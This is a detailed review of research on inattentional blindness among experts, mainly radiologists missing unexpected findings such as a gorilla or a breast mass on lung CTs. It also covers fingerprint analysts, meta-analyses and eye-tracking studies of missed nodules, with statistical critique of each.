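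Half of each group examined a print with a gorilla 1 cm high near the edge, in an area that was smudged or had little useful detail. The other half examined a print with a gorilla that covered nearly all of it and was blended in to look like ridges thickened by extra pressure. Analysts learn to disregard such variation because the same finger leaves thicker or thinner ridges depending on how hard it presses.

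Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed the small gorilla, a difference that could easily be chance. But only two of 20 analysts noticed the large one, compared with nine of 20 novices. The analysts spent an average of 108 seconds on the last pair, while the novices spent 55, so the analysts were not rushing. They also judged 93% of all the pairs correctly, compared with 69% for the novices.

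This is better evidence for strict filtering than the lung study is for freed attention, but it also has weaknesses. The analysts were about 20 years older than the novices on average, and some studies have found more inattentional blindness in older people. The researchers reply that age should have had the same effect with both gorillas, whereas the analysts did worse only with the large one. Professionals may also have been more reluctant to mention something so silly, so the experimenters asked everyone who had not mentioned a gorilla up to three further questions. The difference between analysts and novices disappears if only people who mentioned the gorilla during the task are counted as noticing it. However, everyone who said afterwards that they had seen it could accurately describe where it was and what it looked like.

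Two other studies tested experts with objects that had nothing to do with their work. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, soldiers who regularly monitored security cameras watched a film of a staged crime in which a person in a pirate costume appeared in the background. They noticed the pirate about as often as people with no such experience. In the other study, by Kristen Pammer and colleagues, people judged whether road scenes in photographs were safe. Paramedics with special driver training were less likely than ordinary drivers to notice an unexpected rubbish bin.

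The table below compares the results. As in the calculation above, the p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The row for chiropractic students leaves out those who had heard of the original study.

| Trained group and unexpected object | Trained group: noticed | Comparison group: noticed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, gorilla in a lung CT | 4 of 24 (17%) | 0 of 25 (0%) | .05 |
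| Fourth-year chiropractic students, 75% gorilla | 4 of 20 (20%) | 1 of 23 (4%) | .17 |
| Qualified anaesthetists, gorilla's face in an X-ray | 23 of 547 (4%) | 11 of 152 trainees (7%) | .14 |
| Basketball players, gorilla in a film | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 24 (33%) | .08 |
| Security-camera operators, pirate in a film | 10 of 41 (24%) | 8 of 43 (19%) | .60 |
| Fingerprint analysts, small gorilla | 6 of 20 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | .72 |
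| Fingerprint analysts, large gorilla | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | .03 |
| Trained paramedic drivers, rubbish bin | 0 of 32 (0%) | 7 of 37 (19%) | .01 |

The trained group did better in five of the comparisons and worse in three. The two lowest p-values both come from comparisons in which it did worse, as strict filtering predicts, and in both the object resembled something that the experts had good reason to ignore. But these results are also fragile. If one more fingerprint analyst had noticed the large gorilla, the p-value for that comparison would have been about .08.

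The anaesthetists' results also hint that experience can make people less likely to notice the object. Among trainees, 7.2% noticed it, compared with 5.4% of doctors with up to ten years of experience, 3.1% of those with 11 to 15 years and 2.7% of those with more. De Cassai and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups, but a test for a steady downward trend gives a p-value of about .05. That is as close to the significance threshold as the radiologists' advantage in the lung study, though the effect is in the opposite direction. Experienced doctors may simply have spent less time on the survey.

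*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons between experts and novices from medicine, sport, driving and security. Among the experts, 56% missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of the novices. The experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times the novices' (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 2.28). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so the results are compatible with anything from a modest disadvantage for experts to a considerable advantage. One method of correcting for unpublished studies reduced the ratio to 1.06.

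The average may also hide real differences between situations. Ekelund and colleagues estimate that the true ratio in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.26 to 6.76. In one of the larger studies they included, 67% of experienced police officers noticed a gun on a car's dashboard during a simulated traffic stop, compared with 42% of trainees. In another, medical students were more likely than qualified anaesthetists to notice problems in a film of an operation.

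Strict filtering could explain some of this variation if experts notice more objects that are relevant to their work and fewer that are irrelevant. The road-scene study fits this pattern: the paramedics missed the bin more often than other drivers but noticed pedestrians somewhat more often. Across all 14 comparisons, however, Ekelund and colleagues found a slight trend in the opposite direction. The experts' odds of noticing were 1.13 times the novices' for relevant objects and 2.10 times for irrelevant ones, but these two ratios did not differ significantly.

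The figure for irrelevant objects is less reliable than it looks, partly because it comes from only five samples. One is the chiropractic study by Sannes and colleagues, which had 20 fourth-year and 23 second-year students after excluding those who knew of the original study. Ekelund and colleagues list 60 and 69, so their meta-analysis seems to have counted each student three times, once for every gorilla, which gives this small study too much weight. Their search ended in 2020, so they also left out the fingerprint analysts and the survey of anaesthetists.

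Ekelund and colleagues suggest that skill may not free any attention because being better at a task does not necessarily make it less demanding. The radiologists in the lung study found only 55% of the nodules on average, so the search was still hard for them. A player who can dribble without thinking may have attention to spare, but a radiologist looking for faint nodules within a three-minute limit probably does not. To test this explanation, researchers could give radiologists a search they find almost effortless and see whether their advantage over novices in noticing the unexpected object grows.

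Ekelund and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect as small as the average they found would take more than 500 experts and 500 novices. The median study in their analysis had 73 people in total. The medical evidence does not suggest a larger effect. In a later lung-CT experiment that Hults and colleagues review, years of experience also did not predict who noticed a breast mass.

### Are some people better at noticing?

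Selecting hospital staff who are naturally good at noticing the unexpected also looks unpromising as an alternative to training. *Individual differences in inattentional blindness* (2024), a meta-analysis by Daniel Simons and colleagues, found little link between noticing and scores on tests of attention and memory, or between noticing and 19 measures of personality. In *Inattentional Blindness and Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* (2015), Kreitz, Furley and colleagues tested people with both still and moving displays and concluded that noticing looks more like chance than a stable personal trait.

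Measurement error could hide a real link, though, because each person's single yes or no depends partly on luck, such as where they happened to be looking. Frischkorn (2024), in *Are individual difference in inattentional blindness related to cognitive abilities*, describes a plan by Simons and colleagues to give 2,000 people three different tests each. Ruben Arslan, who reviewed the plan, simulated a trait that correlated about 0.3 with people's underlying tendency to notice. The trait correlated only about 0.07 or 0.08 with the result of any single test. A moderately useful predictor could therefore look almost useless in a study with one test per person, and an employer who relied on one such test would learn very little about a candidate.

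### Is a gorilla a fair test?

A radiologist has no reason to report a gorilla, because it isn't a sign of disease and missing it doesn't harm the patient. According to the article in National Geographic, expert radiologists are useful because they focus narrowly and ignore so much. The fingerprint researchers interpret their result similarly. In their view, an analyst who "sees through" thickened ridges is doing the job well, and missing a gorilla made of them is a side effect.

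One version of this objection is that radiologists saw the gorilla but did not bother to mention it. This is unlikely in the lung study, because the radiologists were asked about the gorilla at the end and had no obvious reason to deny seeing it. The objection is much more serious for the survey of anaesthetists, who were never asked such a question.

Another version is that the radiologists did fail to notice the gorilla but probably wouldn't miss a tumour in the same way. They were searching for small white nodules, and a gorilla is the wrong shape and shade. It also has no medical meaning that might attract a radiologist's attention.

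In one version of the film used in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, a woman left a suspicious parcel on the ground and looked into the camera. Counting operators and members of the public together, 39 of 87 viewers (45%) noticed her, but only 18 of 84 (21%) noticed the pirate. The woman's behaviour was close to what the viewers were watching for. This suggests that an absurd object can be easier to miss than a meaningful one, although the two events also differed in other ways.

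The main argument for using a gorilla is that nobody expects it, whereas radiologists always have some reason to look out for real disease. Hults and colleagues therefore think that objects outside the usual range of incidental findings may measure inattentional blindness better, even though they are less representative of what radiologists need to find.

This is a good defence of using the gorilla to show that inattentional blindness happens to experts, but it does not make 83% an estimate of how often they miss real disease. The rate also depends heavily on how visible the experimenters make the object. The fingerprint researchers adjusted the gorilla in a pilot study until about half of the participants noticed it, because a rate near 50% makes it easiest to detect a difference between groups. If Drew and colleagues had used a bolder gorilla, or shown it in more than five slices, most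 of the radiologists might have noticed it.

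## Experiments with real disease outside the assigned search

The obvious reply to the complaint that no radiologist needs to report a gorilla is to use a real disease instead. Trafton Drew, who led the gorilla study, later did this with Lauren Williams and five other researchers in *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021). As in the gorilla study, they asked radiologists to mark lung nodules on chest CTs, but the last scan came from a patient who also had a large breast mass.

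### A breast mass in a lung scan

Williams and colleagues tested 50 radiologists at a conference and at hospitals in Salt Lake City and Sydney. About half were still in training. Each read a practice scan and six others, clicking on every nodule at least 3 mm across. The researchers supplied no patient history and did not mention any other kind of abnormality.

The last scan contained 11 nodules, a 9.1 cm breast mass, and swollen lymph nodes (lymphadenopathy), which can be a sign that cancer has spread. The mass was visible on 17 of the 66 slices and was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules.

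Afterwards the radiologists answered four yes-or-no questions: whether the last scan had seemed different, whether they had noticed any other medically relevant findings, whether the scan showed signs of breast cancer, and whether it showed signs of swollen lymph nodes. A yes to either of the last two counted as noticing that finding.

Of the 50 radiologists, 33 (66%) missed the mass and 15 (30%) missed the swollen nodes. Among similar radiologists, the true miss rates could plausibly be 52 to 78% for the mass and 19 to 44% for the nodes.

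These miss rates may be slightly too low. Two of the 17 radiologists who said yes when asked about breast cancer, and three of the 35 who said yes about swollen nodes, had just answered that they noticed no other relevant findings. The wording of the later questions may have prompted them to say yes. Counting their answers as misses would raise the rates to 70% for breast cancer and 36% for swollen nodes. A question about a disease the patient did not have would have shown how readily the radiologists said yes.

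Surprisingly, they missed the mass more than twice as often as the nodes. Hults and colleagues suggest this was because the mass lay outside the chest wall and the radiologists were searching inside it. Bruno, a radiologist interviewed by the trade magazine Radiology Today, also thinks errors are more likely when the target is not where the reader expects it. Another possible reason is that lung cancer often spreads to the lymph nodes, so a radiologist looking for lung cancer has more reason to think of them than of the breast.

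### Did experience make a difference?

Radiologists who noticed the mass and those who missed it had similar years of experience (p = .86), found a similar share of the nodules (p = .73), and did not differ significantly in how many chest CTs they read each week (p = .15). Specialists in chest imaging, who made up 40% of the sample, were no better at noticing the mass than the rest (p = .46). None of these measures predicted who noticed the swollen nodes either.

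A high p-value may mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one, so Williams and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors. In their paper, a Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the groups do not differ than if they do. They treated values above 3 as moderate evidence of no difference, values below a third as moderate evidence of a difference, and values in between as inconclusive.

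For the mass, the Bayes factor was 3.35 for years of experience, 3.22 for nodule detection and 1.45 for weekly scans. Suppose someone had thought beforehand that experience was equally likely to matter or not to matter. After seeing a Bayes factor of 3.35, they should put the probability that it does not matter at

3.35 / (3.35 + 1) ≈ 77%.

That still leaves a 23% chance that it does. The same calculation gives 59% for weekly scans.

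The result also depends on how large a difference the researchers have in mind, because data that count against a large difference may still be compatible with a small one. With only 17 radiologists in one group and 33 in the other, the true gap in average experience could be as much as seven or eight years in either direction.

Williams and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of experience and age. Each extra year of experience multiplied the odds of noticing the mass by 0.89, and each extra year of age multiplied them by 1.12. Neither effect was statistically significant. Radiologists gain a year of both at once, so the two effects nearly cancel (0.89 × 1.12 ≈ 1.00).

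The study makes a large benefit from experience unlikely, but the paper's full title is too strong in stating that experience "does not protect" radiologists. The study included only radiologists, so it compares more experience with less and cannot show whether training in radiology helps.

### When radiologists know what to look for

Unlike a gorilla, an abnormality in a real patient's scan may be hard to recognise even for someone looking for it. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* describes nine cancers that emergency doctors had overlooked on CT. When ten emergency physicians read the scans again off duty, all ten missed the same three cancers, which were probably just difficult to see.

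In their second study, Williams and colleagues showed the scan with the breast mass to 30 other radiologists, along with one normal scan. For each scan, the radiologists ticked whichever applied from a list: lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung, or no major findings. Only one of the 30 (3%) missed the mass, and three (10%) missed the nodes.

Subtracting these miss rates from those in the first study, much as Mack and Rock did with their last control trial, leaves 63 percentage points for the mass and 20 for the nodes. The evidence for a real difference is much stronger for the mass than for the nodes, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .053), although the Bayes factor of 0.22 favoured a difference.

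The contrast shows that radiologists can easily see and recognise the mass. The reason so many missed it in the first study is less clear, because the studies differed in several ways. The radiologists in the second study had no nodules to mark and read two scans instead of seven. They took part online using their own computers, and two-thirds were fully qualified, compared with about half in the first study. The difference in seniority is unlikely to explain much of the 63-point gap, given how little experience seemed to matter, but the lighter workload might explain some of it.

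The list is a more serious problem because, besides broadening the search as the researchers intended, it prompted the radiologists to check for a breast mass. Radiologists reading a patient's scan don't get a list of six options that includes the right answers. The 3% is therefore probably too low for an ordinary broad search. The 66% may well be too high, because radiologists in a hospital know that they are responsible for the whole scan.

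Hults and colleagues summarise an experiment with surgeons that comes closer to isolating the effect of the task. Seventy-three surgeons and trainees watched a film of an operation, and 39 of them also counted the movements of two instruments. Only three of the 39 (8%) noticed a swab at the edge of the picture, compared with 16 of the other 34 (47%). But about 90% of each group noticed a suture in the centre. A demanding task can evidently make experts miss something outside the area it concerns, which fits the explanation that radiologists missed the breast mass because it lay outside the lungs.

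Wiechens, Klenke and colleagues (2023), in *Radiodiagnostics of standard orthodontic radiographs*, asked 134 German orthodontists to list every incidental finding on four X-rays of the head and jaws, without telling them which findings to look for. Three dentists and a radiologist had agreed on 28 findings, half of them in the teeth and half elsewhere. On average, the orthodontists found 58% of those in the teeth but only 20% of the rest. Ten orthodontists (7.5%) reported a suspected hardening of an artery in the neck, which can be medically important.

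These misses are not inattentional blindness, because the orthodontists' whole task was to look for incidental findings. Some may be due to a lack of knowledge rather than attention. Orthodontists know teeth much better than sinuses or arteries, and some may not know what a diseased artery looks like on an X-ray. Only 5% of the orthodontists whom the researchers contacted completed the survey, so those who did may be unusual.

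Wiechens and colleagues conclude that time and experience can prevent orthodontists from overlooking findings outside their usual focus. Orthodontists who took longer did find more, both in the teeth and elsewhere, but the results do not directly support the conclusion about experience. Although more experienced orthodontists spent longer on the X-rays, experience was not significantly related to how many findings they reported outside the teeth (p = .62).

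### The same scans in Guangzhou

Lavender and Greer (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in radiology*, gave 32 radiologists at cancer centres in Guangzhou, China, the same seven chest scans, instructions and four questions as the first breast-mass study. They wanted to know whether a short checklist would help, so 18 of the radiologists completed one after each scan and the other 14 did not.

The checklist made no detectable difference to how often radiologists missed the mass, which was 78% with it and 79% without. Altogether, 25 of the 32 radiologists missed the mass. Of the 31 who answered the question about swollen lymph nodes, 14 (45%) had missed them. Both rates are higher than in the original study, but with samples this small the differences could easily be due to chance. Across the two studies, 58 of 82 radiologists (71%) missed the mass.

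The agreement is useful because the two groups were different. The radiologists in Guangzhou were mostly trainees in their twenties and reported reading about 180 scans a week, while those in the original study reported about 41 chest CTs. If reading many scans gave much protection, the Guangzhou group should have done better.

The radiologists read the scans on a tablet, which may not have shown the mass as clearly as a hospital monitor. But they found 88% of the nodules in the last scan, so they could see small details in the lungs. Lavender and Greer did not test whether other radiologists could find the mass on the same tablet when looking for it.

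Twenty-nine of the 32 radiologists said that the last scan had seemed different from the others. Since 25 of the 32 missed the mass, at least 22 must have said so without noticing the scan's most striking abnormality. They may have noticed the swollen nodes, or simply guessed from the question that something was different. Either way, such a vague question is a poor measure of whether they had noticed the mass.

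The replication shows that the first result was not limited to one group of readers. However, it used the same patient as the original study, so it does not measure how often radiologists would miss a different mass. Testing whether the result holds for other scans would take experiments with many patients, each with a clear abnormality outside the assigned search.

### Liver donors and kidney donors

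Hults and colleagues describe a later experiment by Williams, Drew and three of their colleagues, which used several abnormalities and varied which organ the radiologists thought was important. Thirty-seven radiologists read abdominal CTs. The researchers told 18 that the patients were potential liver donors and the other 19 that the patients were potential kidney donors. Four scans were normal, two had liver abnormalities and two had kidney abnormalities. The radiologists reported any region that concerned them and explained why.

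In this design, each abnormality serves as its own comparison. A liver abnormality that is hard to see is equally hard for both groups, so any difference between the groups should come from what they expected.

On average, the radiologists found 1.76 of the four abnormalities (44%). They searched the organ named in the cover story more thoroughly, as the researchers intended, but they missed only about 6% more abnormalities in the other organ, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience made no detectable difference here either.

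This result may contradict the breast-mass study, in which the assigned search apparently had a very large effect, less than it seems to. With 37 radiologists and two abnormalities in each organ, there were 74 chances to find an abnormality in the named organ and 74 in the other, so the margin of error on the difference in detection rates is around 16 percentage points. The Bayes factors were also inconclusive. The experiment therefore did not show that the cover story had no effect, but it does make an effect of 60 points very unlikely.

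The instructions probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the breast-mass study, radiologists were asked to mark nodules, which they could do perfectly without looking at the breast. In the donor study, participants were asked to report anything of concern. Hearing that the patient was donating a liver only suggested where to look first, and an abnormal kidney was still part of the task.

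A more specific question might have had a larger effect. Hults and colleagues mention a case in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists, asked to rule out a melanoma, missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object.

The donor study also gave radiologists more chances to learn. Once they had found one abnormality outside the named organ, they had good reason to check for others in later scans. The breast mass, by contrast, appeared only in the last scan, after several in which they had needed to look only for nodules.

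Finally, the abnormalities in the donor study may have been hard to see. The radiologists missed more than half of them overall, and their miss rate was only slightly lower in the organ they searched more carefully. If an abnormality is difficult to recognise, extra attention may not help much. The breast mass was easy to recognise, so attention could make more difference. Researchers could check this by asking another group to look specifically for the liver and kidney abnormalities, as Williams and colleagues did for the breast mass.

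### Two unexpected findings in one scan

The 66% figure is harder to interpret because the breast-mass scan contained two unexpected findings. Noticing the swollen nodes may have prompted some radiologists to look for other signs of disease, while others may have stopped looking because of satisfaction of search.

Thirty-five radiologists noticed the nodes, but only 17 noticed the mass. So at least 18 of the 33 who missed the mass had noticed something else unexpected in the same scan. These may not be cases of inattentional blindness by the strict definition, because the radiologists may already have known that the scan contained more than nodules.

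A stricter measure would count only the radiologists who noticed neither finding. There were at most 15 of them (30%), since 35 noticed the nodes. If noticing one finding had no effect on noticing the other, the expected share is

0.66 × 0.30 ≈ 20%.

This lower figure is also biased, because the radiologists had two chances to notice something. If the scan had shown the mass alone, the miss rate might well have been far above 20%.

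In an experiment on surgical displays, the detection rate depended on whether each hazard was counted separately or surgeons were credited for noticing either one. Surgeons steered a camera through a model of a head that contained a stray screw and an optic nerve in a dangerous position. Of the 17 who used an ordinary display, seven (41%) noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve, but 12 (71%) noticed at least one of them.

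### Inattentional blindness or divided attention?

Hults and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine. Five were about radiology, four about displays that add computer graphics to a surgeon's view, and five about other tasks, such as monitoring a patient. They conclude that the evidence clearly shows doctors and nurses missing important things during demanding work. But every paper had at least one feature that left the cause of the misses uncertain. They think divided attention may well be a more common reason than inattentional blindness for missing incidental findings.

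Radiologists always have some reason to expect real disease, so the difficulty is partly unavoidable. The table below orders the experiments roughly by how much reason the readers had to expect the disease.

| Experiment | Task | Finding outside the main focus | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues | Mark lung nodules | Gorilla | 83% |
| Williams and colleagues, first study | Mark lung nodules | Breast mass | 66% |
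| Lavender and Greer | Mark lung nodules | Breast mass | 78% |
| Donor study | Report concerning regions | Abnormality in the liver or kidneys | over half |
| Wiechens and colleagues | List incidental findings | Abnormality outside the teeth | 80% |

The orthodontists had the most reason to expect incidental findings, but their miss rate was almost the same as that of the radiologists who had no reason to expect a gorilla. A high miss rate alone is therefore not evidence of inattentional blindness, because readers may also miss a finding that is faint, unfamiliar or one of many.

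Researchers could add the condition that the breast-mass experiments lack by randomly assigning radiologists to one of three instructions for the same scans: mark nodules, mark nodules and report anything else abnormal, or look specifically for a breast mass. If the second group missed the mass almost as often as the first, unexpectedness would explain little, and the main problem would be that searching for nodules leaves too little attention for anything else. If the second group did nearly as well as the third, the narrow instruction would explain most of the first group's misses. The mass should be the only unexpected finding, so that each radiologist gives one clear answer.

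The best remedy for a hospital could depend on which explanation is right. If radiologists miss breast masses on lung scans because they do not expect them, training could teach them to expect such masses and check the breast every time. As Hults and colleagues point out, this would change what radiologists search for without making them better at noticing truly unexpected things. If radiologists already expect such masses but have no attention to spare, another reminder may do little, and more time or fewer scans might help more. Hiring more conscientious radiologists might also help in that case, since Hults and colleagues cite a study in which more conscientious airport baggage screeners missed fewer of the targets they were searching for. If radiologists look carefully but do not recognise the disease, they need to learn what it looks like.

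Any remedy that makes radiologists report more incidental findings will also have drawbacks. In the University of Utah's *Missing the radiological forest for the trees*, Megan Mills, a radiologist who worked on the breast-mass study, notes that following up such findings can mean tests the patient may not need. She also argues that missing one is not necessarily a medical error, since an abnormality can be obvious in hindsight even if a radiologist shouldn't be expected to see it the first time.

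## Eye tracking: where readers looked when they missed something

If a radiologist overlooks a breast mass on a lung scan, the written report cannot show whether they looked directly at the mass or never looked at the breast. An eye tracker usually can. Many researchers who study misses with eye trackers still use a scheme that Kundel, Nodine and Carmody published in 1978.

### Three kinds of miss

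Kundel and his colleagues recorded the eye movements of readers searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, then sorted the missed nodules by how long the gaze had stayed nearby. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules. A miss is a search error if the gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if it stayed within that distance for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer.

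About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 45% were decision errors. So in roughly 70% of the misses, the readers had looked at or near the nodule.

The time limit is based on the idea that readers need a moment to pick out a nodule from the surrounding ribs and blood vessels, and will soon look elsewhere if they don't find one. Readers who look for longer have probably noticed something of interest and may have judged it harmless. A follow-up study by the same group gave this some support, finding that looking for longer than 300 milliseconds did not make readers better at recognising nodules but did make their decisions more accurate.

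Van De Luecht and Reed (2021), in *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, reviewed 25 eye-tracking studies of lung nodules. Readers who correctly passed over a healthy area usually did so within a second. But in one study of chest X-rays, readers had looked at the nodule for more than a second in 65% of the misses. At least some of these nodules probably didn't look like ordinary lung to the readers who missed them.

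In the X-ray study just mentioned, readers who looked at a nodule and missed it spent an average of 3.1 seconds on it. In other studies from the same review, which were experiments on readers' expectations, the average was between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. Under the 600-millisecond rule, the typical miss would be a decision error in the X-ray study and a recognition error in the expectation experiments. The nodules and instructions differed between these studies, so there may be no typical miss.

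### Classifying a single miss

Suppose a radiologist fails to report a nodule on a chest X-ray. The eye tracker recorded three fixations nearby: 240 milliseconds at 1.2 degrees from the centre of the nodule, 260 milliseconds at 1.7 degrees, and 210 milliseconds at 2.5 degrees. These fixations are invented, but researchers have used every pairing of radius and time limit in the table except the 2-degree radius with the time limit shown for it.

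| Radius around the nodule | Time limit | Dwell time inside the radius | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 degrees | 600 ms | 710 ms | Decision error |
| 2.8 degrees | 1,000 ms | 710 ms | Recognition error |
| 2 degrees | 600 ms | 500 ms | Recognition error |
| 1 degree | 600 ms | 0 ms | Search error |

The same eye movements can therefore count as any of the three kinds of miss. A tracking error of half a degree could also change the result in the last row by moving the nearest fixation inside the circle.

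Researchers must also decide whether to add the fixations together. The longest one here lasted only 260 milliseconds, which is about average for a fixation, so hardly any misses would count as decision errors if a single fixation had to reach 600 milliseconds.

A wide radius is also a problem, because the radiologist may have been examining something else within it. At a viewing distance of 70 cm, a radius of 2.8 degrees is about 3.4 cm, which makes a circle nearly 7 cm across. On a chest X-ray, a circle of that size contains plenty of ribs and vessels.

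The time limits are conventions. Brunyé and colleagues mention one group that used 1,000 milliseconds instead of 600, and *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of people checking aircraft engine blades for damage, gives the same range of 600 to 1,000. Gregory DiGirolamo, a psychologist who studies missed nodules, calls the threshold "arbitrary" in *Eye-tracking to find missed Lung Nodules* (2022). The radiologists who looked at the gorilla in the lung scan did so for an average of 547 milliseconds. With a limit of 500, the typical case would be classed as a decision error, which implies that the radiologist considered the gorilla and judged it normal, and few radiologists would do that.

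*From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so no single time threshold is likely to suit them all. A long look also doesn't prove that the reader recognised anything. Brunyé and colleagues note that people also look for longer when they are struggling to identify something. A miss classed as a "decision error" might therefore be one where the reader looked at a nodule for two seconds without recognising it.

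### Different images produce different misses

The proportions Kundel's group found for chest X-rays do not hold for every kind of image. According to *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation*, decision errors made up a relatively small share of the misses in a study of chest CT. In virtual "fly-throughs" of the colon, most misses were recognition errors and almost none were search errors. In three-dimensional breast images, search and recognition errors were about equally common when readers missed tiny specks of calcium, but missed masses were mainly recognition errors.

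Wu and Wolfe suggest why CT might change the balance of errors. A shadow that is ambiguous on a flat X-ray is often clear on a stack of slices, so readers should make fewer wrong decisions. But CT also produces far more images, which puts pressure on readers to move quickly and may lead them to leave more of the lung unsearched.

Van De Luecht and Reed conclude that most errors in lung nodule detection are decision errors, but they put these at 30 to 45% of errors, which makes them the most common kind rather than a majority. They also conclude that incomplete search did not cause missed lesions, because readers rarely missed a nodule without looking at it. That conclusion is too general, since search errors made up 30% of the errors in the 1978 study, and it fits CT even less well.

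The classification has been more useful for testing the old idea that satisfaction of search occurs because radiologists stop looking after they find one abnormality. If that is right, most missed second abnormalities should be search errors. In one study, however, readers had fixated about 90% of the targets they missed. In a chest X-ray study that Wu and Wolfe describe, very few of the misses were search errors, while 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors. Brunyé and colleagues cite later work in which finding one nodule did not make radiologists worse at detecting others, but did change how willing they were to report them. Search errors were more common in some studies of the abdomen, so stopping early may still explain part of the effect there.

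Experience also affects where readers look. In a study of pathologists, novices spent more time than experts on eye-catching regions that had no bearing on the diagnosis, and returned to them nearly three times as often.

### How much of a lung do radiologists search?

Geoffrey Rubin and colleagues tried to measure this in *Characterizing Search, Recognition, and Decision in the Detection of Lung Nodules* (2015). They put 157 artificial nodules, each 5 mm across, at random places in 40 lung CTs and asked 13 radiologists to find them. With real nodules, researchers usually rely on a panel of experts to decide which spots are nodules, and the experts often disagree.

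The researchers matched each gaze point to the slice on screen, then counted all the lung tissue within 50 pixels of it, or about 3 cm in the patient's body, as searched. The "gaze volume" is the total amount of this tissue, counting each part only once however often the radiologist looked at it. Dividing it by the volume of the lungs gives the proportion searched:

coverage = lung tissue within 50 pixels of any gaze point / all lung tissue.

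On average, the radiologists spent 3 minutes and 16 seconds on a scan and covered 26.7% of the lung. The least successful found 47 of the 157 nodules (30%) and the most successful found 114 (73%).

In a review, *Lung Nodule and Cancer Detection in CT Screening* (2015), Rubin also gives the averages needed to sort the misses. About 75% of the nodules fell inside the radiologists' gaze volumes, and the radiologists reported 65% of those. The share of all nodules that they found was therefore

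0.75 × 0.65 ≈ 49%.

In the study by Rubin's team, radiologists missed 25% of the nodules through search errors, meaning the nodules lay outside the gaze volume. They missed another 26% that lay inside it. So about half of the misses were search errors, compared with 30% in the 1978 study of X-rays. Rubin's team did not use a time limit to divide the other half into recognition and decision errors.

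The radiologists covered 27% of the lung but came near 75% of the nodules. Because the nodules were in random places, the radiologists should have come near only about 27% of them if the nodules hadn't influenced where they looked. They must often have glimpsed a nodule from outside the 50-pixel circle and then looked towards it. Wu and Wolfe cite this study as an example of experts learning where they don't need to look, but knowing where real nodules tend to grow would not have helped with randomly placed ones.

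Even the nodules the radiologists missed seem to have attracted their gaze. About half (26 of every 51) were inside the gaze volume, nearly twice the proportion expected by chance. The comparison is rough, because a nodule appears on several slices and so has several chances to be near the gaze. A missed nodule might also be close to one the radiologist found.

Radiologists' gaze came within 50 pixels of 990 of the 992 nodules they correctly reported, but this is weak support for the 50-pixel radius because it is little guide to how far away they could notice a nodule. A radiologist who notices one from further away will normally look straight at it before reporting it.

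Radiologists who covered more of the lung tended to find more nodules (r = .62). With only 13 readers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .1 to .9. Making radiologists cover more might not help, since those who search widely may also be more careful in other ways.

### What "looked at" means when the image moves

On a CT, a nodule is on the screen only while the radiologist is viewing the right slices. The scans in Rubin's study had slices 1.25 mm apart, so a 5 mm nodule would appear on about four of them. If a radiologist spends 196 seconds on a scan of 300 slices, and divides the time evenly, each nodule is on the screen for

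4 × 196 / 300 ≈ 2.6 seconds.

That is the total over every pass through the stack. Rubin describes one reader who made nine passes, which would leave about 0.3 seconds per pass, or roughly one fixation.

On CT, a radiologist's eyes can stay still while a nodule scrolls in and out of view, so a short dwell time may mean only that the radiologist was scrolling quickly. Kundel's group devised the 600-millisecond limit for still images, and it needs testing on CT before it is used there. A brief view may even be more useful on CT than on a still image, because a nodule that suddenly appears resembles a moving object, and people are good at detecting motion.

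The errors radiologists make also vary with how they scroll. Search errors accounted for about 60% of misses among scanners, who look widely across each slice, but only 30% among drillers. Drillers also found more of the nodules (60% versus 48%). But drillers read about 45 chest CTs a week and scanners about 20, so the difference may be due to practice.

Researchers also disagree about the radius to use when estimating coverage. Van De Luecht and Reed put the functional visual field at 5 degrees on X-rays and 2.7 degrees on CT. They treat the 5 degrees as a radius, but *Distraction in diagnostic radiology* describes 5 degrees as the usual diameter, which makes the area a quarter as large. That study used 2.5 degrees for CT because nobody knew the right figure. In the studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, estimates of the share of the lung that readers covered on CT ranged from 26.7%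 to 69%.

There may be no single right figure for the area around the point of gaze in which a reader can detect a nodule. Rubin, Tall and colleagues found in *Perception of Lesions in the Gaze Cone Periphery* that this area depended on the nodule's size and the complexity of the lung around it. A radiologist might have searched a region well enough to find a large nodule but not a small one beside a vessel.

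### Do radiologists detect nodules without knowing it?

If missed nodules attract the gaze, radiologists may register them without being aware of it. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, claim that this happens. Six radiologists and six people with no medical training searched 18 chest CTs, nine of them normal and nine containing a total of 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59% of the nodules on average.

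The researchers compared the places where radiologists had missed a nodule with the same places on normal scans. The radiologists looked at the missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds and at the normal tissue for 175 (p = .005). Their pupils were also about 7% larger in area when they looked at the missed nodules (p = .04). The untrained group showed no significant difference in either measure.

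The difference in dwell time is 53 milliseconds, about a quarter of a fixation. It could arise if radiologists made one extra fixation on about one in four missed nodules. If the statistical test used one average per radiologist, the true difference could plausibly be between about 25 and 80 milliseconds.

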